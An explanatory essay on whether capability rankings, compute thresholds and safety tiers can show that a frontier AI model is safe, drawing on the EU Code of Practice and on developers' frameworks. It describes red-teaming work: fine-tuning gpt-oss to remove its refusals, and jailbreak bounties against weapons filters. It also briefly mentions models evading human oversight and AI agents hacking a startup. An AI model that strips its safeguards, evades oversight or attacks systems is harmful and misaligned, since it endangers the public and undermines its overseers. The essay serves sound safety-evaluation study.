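# Whether ranking AI models by capability can establish that a model is safe

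## How models are ranked by capability, and what safe means

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model near the limit of what current AI can do. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests how well it performs tasks that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The results give a capability ranking, which orders models by measured ability. They may also place the model in a capability tier, a range of ability for which the developer or a law requires certain safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that prevents harm, from training a model to refuse certain requests to limiting who can use it. The threshold is the level of ability at which a model enters a higher tier.

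People often justify releasing a model by pointing to its low capability tier or its rank below a model already on the market. In both cases, they use what the model can do to predict what will happen once people have it. Whether that inference is valid depends on what the ranking measures and what "safe" means.

### Compute, overall ability and dangerous domains

The simplest ranking uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which can be found without running the model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU classes a model trained with more than 10^23 operations as general-purpose, and its developer has transparency and copyright duties. Above 10^25, the current rules class the model as posing systemic risk, and its developer must also ensure that it is safe and secure. GPT-4, released in 2023, is already above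 the higher threshold, so that threshold does little to distinguish between today's strongest models.

The EU threshold is also only a presumption. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model on its own initiative if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and, according to the National Law Review, reserves its most demanding duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A federal executive order used the same 10^26 figure, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked.

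Compute is a practical measure for regulators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. But compute is only loosely related to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large, benign ones.

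The link between training compute and capability is also weakening. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes the growing importance of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and of test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to build a frontier-level model while staying under a compute line: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using a lot of test-time compute. In Ansari's hypothetical example of the last, an ability takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps 10^24 if it can sample many answers or reason at length. The model's training compute would then fall from ten times the EU line to a tenth of it, with no loss of ability.

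Researchers have not settled whether compute thresholds are sound policy, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) documents. There is more agreement on using them as an initial filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists this first among their functions, and both the California report and the Frontier Model Forum later came to the same view. In the EU, the European Commission's text of *Recital 111* likewise calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold. An initial filter can identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, but it cannot replace that scrutiny.

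Other rankings use test results. An overall ability index combines scores from many benchmarks (standardised tests in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming) into one number, by averaging or with a statistical model. The argument for using general tests to judge danger is that models that do well in one area tend to do well in others. For comparing models, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) favours benchmarks that correlate strongly with performance in specialised domains, so that a developer need not test every dangerous domain exhaustively. It also warns that two models can score similarly on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk.

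Developers' safety policies mostly set separate capability thresholds for each domain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, covers twelve companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. The most common concerns are biological weapons (often grouped with chemical weapons, or with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons), cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Most of the thresholds are described in words. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The policies of xAI and Magic, unlike most, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A model can be above the threshold for cyberattacks and below the one for biology, and a single rank can't show that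 difference.

The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds a compromise. A limit on risk, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, would bear most directly on whether a model is safe, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for frontier AI. Compute is easy to count but is a poor guide to harm. Capability is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to harm than compute.

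### One evaluation, from scenario to tier

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. The steps below follow the Frontier Model Forum's general account of its members' practice, with biology as the example.

The evaluation begins with a threat scenario, which the developer writes with outside biologists. For example, a person with basic technical training might want to produce and spread a known pathogen. The developer and biologists then ask what stops such people today. One plausible answer is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, because experiments fail and a novice cannot work out why. The Forum calls this kind of obstacle a bottleneck, and the evaluation tests whether the model removes it.

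Testers won't have novices grow a pathogen, so they next choose proxy tasks to stand in for the skill in the scenario. One proxy is a set of questions, some with images, about what went wrong in a virology experiment. Another is LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research tasks. The evaluation can be no better than the match between the proxy and the skill.

Testers then have to get the model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score close to zero even if it knows the answers. So developers keep test versions with fewer refusals, sometimes fine-tune them on the relevant subject, and try different prompts, tools and amounts of reasoning. The Forum bases the amount of effort required on what realistic adversaries could achieve, with some allowance for techniques that people will discover after release. The European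 Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a similar minimum for general-purpose AI (GPAI). It is a set of commitments that developers can sign to comply with part of the AI Act. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers, and must test with tools and supporting software like those the model will have in use.

The model's score has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose the model gets 40 per cent of the troubleshooting questions right and practising virologists get 60 (both numbers are invented). The virologists' score depends on how much time they had, whether they could look things up, and whether anyone paid them to try hard. If a novice with the model performs well below expert level, a developer can take that as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that risk becomes unacceptable only as ability approaches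 the expert's. Someone also has to decide whether 40 against 60 is "well below", and the Forum counts translating scores into real-world barriers among the hardest parts of the exercise.

The developer's decision about whether a model reaches the threshold sets its tier. If the developer concludes that the model falls short, which is called a rule-out, the model can go ahead without the higher tier's safeguards. If the model clears every bottleneck experts identified, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or run a more realistic test, such as a threat simulation. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a stand-in for a whole sequence of steps, some using the model and others working without it. The difference in success between the two groups is the uplift. Although an evaluation produces a measurement, the tier is a judgement based on the scenario and every choice made after it.

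### Safe enough, for whom and in what form

No useful model carries zero risk, so "safe" has to mean that residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, is acceptable in a stated deployment. The European Commission's Code sets a similar standard. Signatories may put a model on the market only if they have determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, improvements after the assessment, and users getting around safeguards.

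Whether a risk is acceptable depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an 85 per cent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one are both acceptable, but a 95 per cent chance of the first and a 5 per cent chance of the second are not. These cut-offs are illustrative, and no test result could supply the real ones, because they depend on how much risk a society will accept. Caputo and colleagues consider this a political choice and note that, without regulation, companies currently make it.

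Under the EU rules, the decision to release a model depends on whether its risk is acceptable. But for the gravest categories (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation), the Code has developers define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities. They may also include the model's tendencies or estimates of risk, but need not. They must then justify how using those tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable, so the justification has to show why a model that cannot do much is safe.

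A model is a trained network. A system is that network plus the software around it, which can supply tools, memory and instructions, or filter inputs and outputs. A deployment makes the system available to particular users on particular terms. A developer could offer the same model to the public behind strict filters, to vetted researchers without them, or to everyone as a downloadable file. The level of risk would differ across these deployments, but the model would hold the same place in a ranking of models.

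The Code's glossary notes that one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For assessing risk, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. For comparing one model with another, it means a single version. A developer who treats a comparison as a risk assessment therefore leaves out any other versions that contribute to the risk.

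### One factor among several

The Code also lists potential sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (things a model tends to do) and 13 entries for the model's configuration and surroundings, such as access to tools, the number of users and how easily someone could remove the guardrails. Capability tests do not measure well over half of the items on this list, although the number of entries does not show how important they are, and the list is not meant to be complete.

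For a single threat scenario, a rough formula shows how the pieces fit together:

expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past safeguards × added chance of success × harm per success

Attempts come from people who intend harm, or from the model itself if it tends to act against its instructions. Access rules and safeguards determine how many attempts get through. Uplift, the added chance that an attempt succeeds, is the term that capability evaluations try to estimate. Harm per success depends on exposure, meaning how many people or systems are within reach and how well defended they are.

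In a hypothetical comparison of two models, the weaker adds 1 percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, and anyone can download it, so its safeguards stop nobody. The stronger adds 4 points, but its filters stop 95 per cent of attempts. With 100 attempts on each, the weaker model yields one additional successful attack on average (100 × 1 × 0.01) and the stronger yields 0.2 (100 × 0.05 × 0.04), so the lower-ranked model carries five times the risk.

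The same formula shows why capability deserves so much attention. If the added chance of success really is zero, the product is zero however many people try and however poor the filters are, so no other evidence about the model would matter for that scenario. But tests only estimate that chance, and Caputo and colleagues note that one drawback of capability evaluations is that they give only a lower bound on what a model can do. The terms also affect one another. The Code's list of capabilities includes evading human oversight, so a more capable model may raise the chance of getting past safeguards as well as the chance of success afterwards.

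### Three inferences and four views

People who argue from a ranking to safety use one of three inferences.

- **"Below the line, so safe."** The model has not reached the threshold in a dangerous domain, so its risk is low enough even without special safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this reasoning where tests show that a key bottleneck would remain even if the model were widely shared.
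- **"Weaker than a model already judged safe, so safe."** Here the comparison is with a reference model, one that somebody has already assessed. The Forum accepts this too, if the reference model was safe without safeguards.
- **"Same tier, so equally safe."** Two models have similar abilities, one of them is acceptable with certain safeguards, and so the other is acceptable with the same ones. The Forum's version requires the developer to implement those safeguards in a similar way.

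Under the European Commission's Code, a model can skip independent external evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. To qualify, it must have lower or equal benchmark scores, and its developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference in propensities, safeguards or other characteristics that would materially increase the risk. A reference model that was on the market before the Code's publication need not have gone through the Code's full assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Exemption from the Code's security commitment depends on capability alone, and applies to any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

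There are four competing views on how much a model's capability ranking can show about its safety. The most favourable is that a low ranking from careful tests is real evidence of safety, because a model that cannot do the harmful thing cannot cause the harm. Another is that a model's tier only determines how much its developer must prove before release, and the developer still has to provide the proof. Sceptics about testing argue that a model's failure on a test shows only what particular testers could not get it to do, which can never establish that it is safe. Sceptics about the danger argue that high scores exaggerate the threat, because real attacks also need materials, skill and opportunity that the tests leave out.

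## The case that a low ranking shows safety

On the most favourable view, a model that can't do the harmful thing is safe even if all its safeguards fail. This may be the only kind of safety argument that works when anyone can download the model, because they can then remove its safeguards.

To argue from a low ranking that a model is safe, a developer can either test the model directly for the dangerous ability or compare it with a reference model.

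### The inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through the argument from direct tests, using cyberattacks as their subject. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Theirs rests on inability, meaning that the system could not do the harmful thing even with no safeguards at all. They chose inability as the simplest and best understood reason to expect that a system won't behave in a certain way, and observed that developers were already relying on it, often without spelling it out. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

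1. To cause the harm, an attacker needs the model to supply capability C.
2. If the model had C, the tests would reveal it.
3. The model failed the tests.
4. So the model lacks C, and it cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt one of them.

For premise 1, the developer lists what Goemans and colleagues call risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a person with technical training but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Capability C is then the ability to raise that person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

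Developers can't test every combination of attacker, method and target, so under the template they start with the ones that require the least sophisticated abilities but could still cause serious harm. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. A low ranking is therefore informative, because the developer only has to show that the model falls below the minimum ability needed for serious harm.

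The proxy tasks for premise 2 are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The template uses one set of challenges for discovering weaknesses and another for exploiting them. It then replaces the claim "the model cannot help a non-expert attack infrastructure" with "the model scored below apprentice level on both sets".

As in the biology example, the result depends on how closely the proxy tasks match the real skill, how the human baseline is set, and how fully testers elicit the model's abilities. The best baseline here comes from having non-experts and apprentices try the same challenges with only internet search.

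The argument therefore depends mostly on Premise 2. Premise 3 is a record of scores, which an independent reviewer can check for mistakes. Security experts can debate Premise 1, a claim about how attacks work, using evidence from past attacks, though some methods are secret. Premise 2 is a claim about what would have happened if the model had been more capable than it seemed, which no score can confirm by itself.

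Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the argument could fail. A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to pick tasks that its model does badly on, so they suggest that outsiders validate the choice of tasks. They also recommend setting the threshold conservatively, so that a model somewhat more capable than its scores indicate would still lack the dangerous ability.

Their case doesn't rest on inability alone, either. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which a developer can list and test for, and novel ones, which it may not foresee. For novel attacks they rely on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that harm could outpace the monitoring, and that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source model offline once copies are circulating. The inability argument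 is therefore most useful for open-source models, where the safeguards against novel attacks are weakest.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a related safety case that sets red lines and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them. The paper includes a disclaimer that a case with this structure might not be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

### The comparison with a reference model

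The second route needs no threshold for dangerous ability:

1. The reference model is safe as deployed.
2. The new model is no more capable than the reference model in any relevant respect.
3. The safeguards, tools and users are the same for both.
4. So the new model is safe.

Under the rough formula for expected harm, if the new model's added chance of success is no higher than the comparison model's, and the other three terms (attempts, the chance of getting past safeguards and harm per success) are the same for both, the new model's expected harm cannot be higher. The developer can reach this conclusion without knowing any of the four numbers, which is a considerable advantage when nobody can estimate them well.

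The argument depends mostly on premise 2, especially the words "any relevant respect". Benchmarks test only a sample of a model's abilities, so a model can rank lower on them and still be better at something they don't test. Premise 3 is also stronger than it may seem. If a smaller model is much cheaper to run, attackers may make more attempts with it. If the model added half as much to the chance of success per attempt, but attackers made three times as many attempts, the expected harm would be one and a half times as great.

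Premise 1 also needs support. If the developer called the reference model safe because it failed a set of dangerous-capability tests, every weakness in those tests is also a weakness in the comparison.

### The comparison in the EU Code

The EU's conditions for this comparison are in Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A developer applies the conditions separately to each systemic risk, so a model can meet them for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

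A "safe reference model" must have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the European AI Office must have received its Model Report, the document in which a developer justifies a release. Models that were on the market before the chapter's publication are exempt from both requirements. For all safe reference models, the developer must know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and other characteristics, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. Under the Code, developers are assumed to know enough about their own models. The same applies to any other model if the developer has all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.

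A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" only if it introduces no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, and has no known differences that suggest a material increase in risk. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase. The benchmarks can be light-weight but must be at least state of the art, and the Code allows a negligible margin of error when comparing scores. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. It must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

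Suppose a developer launches three models, Large, Medium and Small, on the same day through its own service, with the same filters and tools. Large is the developer's most capable model yet and has no reference model, so it goes through the full assessment. Once the AI Office has Large's Model Report, Large can serve as the reference for the other two. The developer therefore has to complete Large's assessment and submit its report first.

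For cyberattacks, the developer runs three short benchmarks. Large scores 62, 48 and 71 per cent, Medium 55, 40 and 66, and Small 31, 22 and 45 (all invented). Both smaller models score lower than Large on every benchmark, so they meet the benchmark condition. If Medium had scored 55, 52 and 50, its average would still have been lower than Large's, at 52 against 60. But the Code compares the models on each benchmark separately, so the developer would have to show that Medium's four-point lead on the second made no material difference to the risk, or assess Medium without the exemption.

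Now suppose the developer lets anyone download Small. Its scores stay the same, but its users, unlike Large's, can remove its safeguards. Small's lower ranking no longer shows that it is safe, unless Large's risk would have been acceptable without safeguards.

If Medium and Small do qualify, the developer can skip external evaluation before release. After release, it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to a model for the risks on which that model qualifies. It also does not have to publish a summary of the model's report, and if all its models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework.

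Another exemption excuses a developer from the rule that it must update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, treats each of these updates as a full new risk assessment. To be exempt, a model must qualify on every risk the developer has identified. Medium and Small would benefit little because they are not the developer's most capable models, but a refreshed version of Large with equal scores might benefit more.

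The developer still evaluates Medium and Small itself, monitors them after release, reports serious incidents and explains in a Model Report how each model meets the conditions. The exemptions mostly remove requirements for outside scrutiny and publication. That is reasonable if outsiders have examined Large thoroughly. It is less reasonable if Large qualified as the reference model only by being on the market before July 2025, because it may then never have had an external evaluation under the Code.

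A reference model can also lose its status, for example when new evidence suggests that its risk is unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it had skipped. During that time, Medium and Small could stay on sale even though the first premise of the argument for their safety had failed, unless other parts of the Code required the developer to act sooner.

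### A real release: gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune such models to bypass refusals or to do harm directly, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. It reports that the larger model, as released, did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. That result does not show what the model could do after an attacker fine-tuned it.

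In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker assumed to have strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to train a model comparable to gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, which reward a model for giving the answers its trainers want.

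The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser.

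The main reference model was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, so both models being compared had their refusals removed. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The results on OpenAI's own biology tests were as follows.

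| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (practical know-how, multiple choice) | 80% | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in protocols) | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on creating a biological threat) | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
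| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 80th percentile of 12 biologists with PhDs | Lower | Significantly better |

Fine-tuning made a large difference on some of these tests. The released model scored about zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned model still fell short of experts, even after training aimed at that skill. In four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the fine-tuned model was on average about level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

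The cyberattack results favoured o3 more clearly, with no version of gpt-oss beating it on any test. In five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Training on the challenges produced a slight gain on professional-level ones, within the margin of error, and none of the other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. A patient attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses, but the number would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

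OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain, and the results contributed to the decision to release.

The study is a serious attempt to support premise 2 of both arguments. Most developers releasing open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what the model could do after someone modified it. The uneven treatment of the models also strengthens the study's evidence. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, and they expected most differences in set-up to help gpt-oss. If gpt-oss still scored below another model, the gap was probably real. They do list reasons they could have underestimated gpt-oss, including small training sets, simple supporting software and the possibility that further training on biology texts would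 have added knowledge.

The comparison with o3 depends mostly on the verdict that o3 was below the High threshold, and the evidence for that verdict is thinner. METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted 9. METR described o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 was already above the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI had used for it, so the verdict depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. METR asked for clear criteria for what would count as High, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far o3 was from the threshold, although they can see that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3.

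METR's role was limited. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI approved METR's post before publication, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

The comparison with other open-weight models supports a conclusion about the added risk of releasing gpt-oss, not about whether it is safe. Nobody had shown that DeepSeek R1-0528 or Kimi K2 was safe, but both were already available, so an attacker would gain little from having gpt-oss as well. Wallace and colleagues describe the added risk as small, but warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. If ten releases each add 3 points to a test score, the score rises by 30 points, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model changed little.

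Under the EU Code's conditions, o3 would be an awkward reference model for gpt-oss. The one-point lead on Tacit Knowledge might count as negligible, but users reached o3 through OpenAI's services, with safeguards in place, while anyone could download gpt-oss. The comparison could work only if o3's risk would have been acceptable without those safeguards, so the argument again depends on whether o3 lacked the dangerous abilities.

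### Models far behind the frontier

The case is much easier to make for a model with a wide gap between its ability and any dangerous level. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, shows how such a developer might proceed. The developer treats its model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

- It scores below a general capability threshold on every one of a set of standard benchmarks. The policy suggests setting these scores conservatively below the best of early 2024.
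- It scores well below both human experts and the leading models of that period on cheap tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

The policy leaves the thresholds blank but gives scores for comparison. On a multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, human experts score 79 per cent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1 and GPT-4o 57.4. A developer might set its threshold at 45 per cent, 34 points below the experts. If the model fails any of the three conditions, the developer tests it intensively, fine-tuning it and making serious attempts to draw out its full ability. The developer repeats that testing at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one it tested.

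The condition on special training covers models that general benchmarks would miss because they are weak overall but have learned a great deal about pathogens. The policy also uses a date to tie "behind the frontier" to a fixed level of ability. If a developer instead defined it as two years behind the current leader, the threshold would rise every year and eventually pass the point of danger.

A poor test of a model far behind the frontier can leave less doubt than a good test of a model near it, because the weaker model is less likely to have a dangerous ability in the first place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model near the frontier has a 30 per cent chance of having a certain dangerous ability, and that the tests would catch it 80 per cent of the time and never find it in a model that lacks it. If the tests don't find the ability, the chance that the model has it drops to about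 8 per cent (0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7)). For a model far behind, the starting chance might be 1 per cent. Even if the tests would catch the ability only half the time, not finding it lowers the chance to about 0.5 per cent.

Most of the reassurance in that second case comes from the starting figure of 1 per cent. The developer can use the ranking to justify a low figure by pointing to more capable models that have been tested thoroughly and haven't shown the ability. Even under METR's stricter procedure for frontier models, a developer can sometimes argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that has been through the evaluations.

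Skipping external evaluations of weaker models saves a lot of time. The Code names four systemic risks that every developer must consider, so Large, Medium and Small would need twelve external evaluations, one for each model and risk. If Medium and Small qualify on all four risks, only Large's four evaluations remain. The Code gives 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations, so the other eight would take at least 160 business days if done one after another. Qualified evaluators are also scarce enough that the Code makes an exception for developers who search for one and fail. If evaluators don't have to confirm that Small is weaker than Large, they can spend more time on Large, where a dangerous ability is more likely to turn up.

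## The case that a tier only sets the burden of proof

The inability argument no longer applies once a model can cause the harm in question, and as models improve, more of them can. Most developers' frameworks therefore use capability tiers to determine which safeguards a developer has to show are working before it releases a model. Placing a model in a tier does not show that those safeguards work.

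With the rough formula for expected harm, a developer can use an estimate of uplift and a limit on acceptable harm to work out what share of attempts the safeguards may let through. In an invented example, 100 people attempt an attack each year and the limit is an average of 0.1 additional successes a year. If the model raises an attempt's chance of success by 1 percentage point, the safeguards can let through 10 per cent of attempts (100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1). If a stronger model raises it by 10 points, they can let through only 1 per cent. The capability result sets that 1 per cent target, but only a test of the safeguards would show whether they meet it or let through, say, 30 per cent.

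Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one such test in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic wanted to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all those outsiders combined. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounty programmes it had run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. Anthropic judged its own result, and doing as well as the outsiders doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain. But the result is still evidence about a safeguard, which a ranking of models could not have provided.

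A model in the lowest tier needs no special safeguards, so the developer only has to prove that the model belongs there, which is the inability argument. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy explicitly put this burden on the developer. It replaced a fixed list of tests and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds.

### What the three frameworks require

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share this structure but differ in what counts as a threshold and in how firmly they commit the company to act on it.

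| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a tier | Any of four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open unprecedented new ones | A capability level at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations |
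| What the tier requires | A strong argument that the risk is contained, as a recommendation to the whole industry; Anthropic lists its own plans separately | High: safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. Critical: such safeguards during development too | Plans for reducing the risk, including security for the model |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and a trust | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |

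Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attached a list of controls to each AI Safety Level. The company found such lists too rigid for future models, so the 2026 version instead describes the argument a developer should make. For models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover both users of the product and people who steal the model's weights. For novel weapons, it also has to cover well-funded teams with expert staff. For automated research, it also has to cover the most capable states and the company's own employees, including its chief executive. The developer therefore has to rule out harm by more formidable people as the model's capability rises.

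Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the High and Critical tiers differ mainly in when the proof is due. A developer can train a High model first and finish the safeguards before release, but a Critical model needs them during development. Otherwise someone could steal the model, or it could do damage during a test. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how much assurance is enough. "Sufficiently minimise" could mean stopping nine attempts in ten or 999 in a thousand. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, it would add regular monitoring and protections against dangerous cyber capabilities.

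Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from the risk a model would pose without extra mitigations. Its latest version raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the update an improvement but calls the new governance section thin, because the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

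The same capability can put a model in a high tier at one company and in no tier at another. OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks, while none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers them. Yet according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had limited the release of a model called Mythos because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic saw a risk that its thresholds didn't cover, so the absence of a tier was not evidence that the model was safe.

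### Acting as if a model had crossed the threshold

An evaluation can show that a model has reached a threshold, show that it hasn't, or be inconclusive. Developers increasingly get inconclusive results. Anthropic found that its biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). A developer can then use precautionary classification, which means applying the higher tier's safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold.

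Precaution makes sense when one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without the extra safeguards would be 50 times as bad as applying them (an invented ratio), and that the safeguards would prevent the harm. Then they are worth applying whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 2 per cent. In the earlier example of a model near the frontier, that chance was still about 8 per cent after clean test results, so by this reasoning the developer should apply the safeguards.

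In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates software for its user. The company treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, according to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time, again as a precaution.

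With GPT-6 Astra, the doubt concerned the Critical tier and arose well before release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies as Critical if it can find previously unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra qualified. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal test results and expert assessments.

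OpenAI acted before Astra's classification was final. It was already moving work on more capable models into isolated test environments, restricting their access to networks and tools, and encrypting the weights more strongly. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet these stricter requirements and monitored the model for risky actions. It also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's cyber capabilities before release. By 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company was describing preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold.

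On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating, and two days later it began a restricted release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities. OpenAI had put controls in place as a precaution more than three weeks before it assigned the tier.

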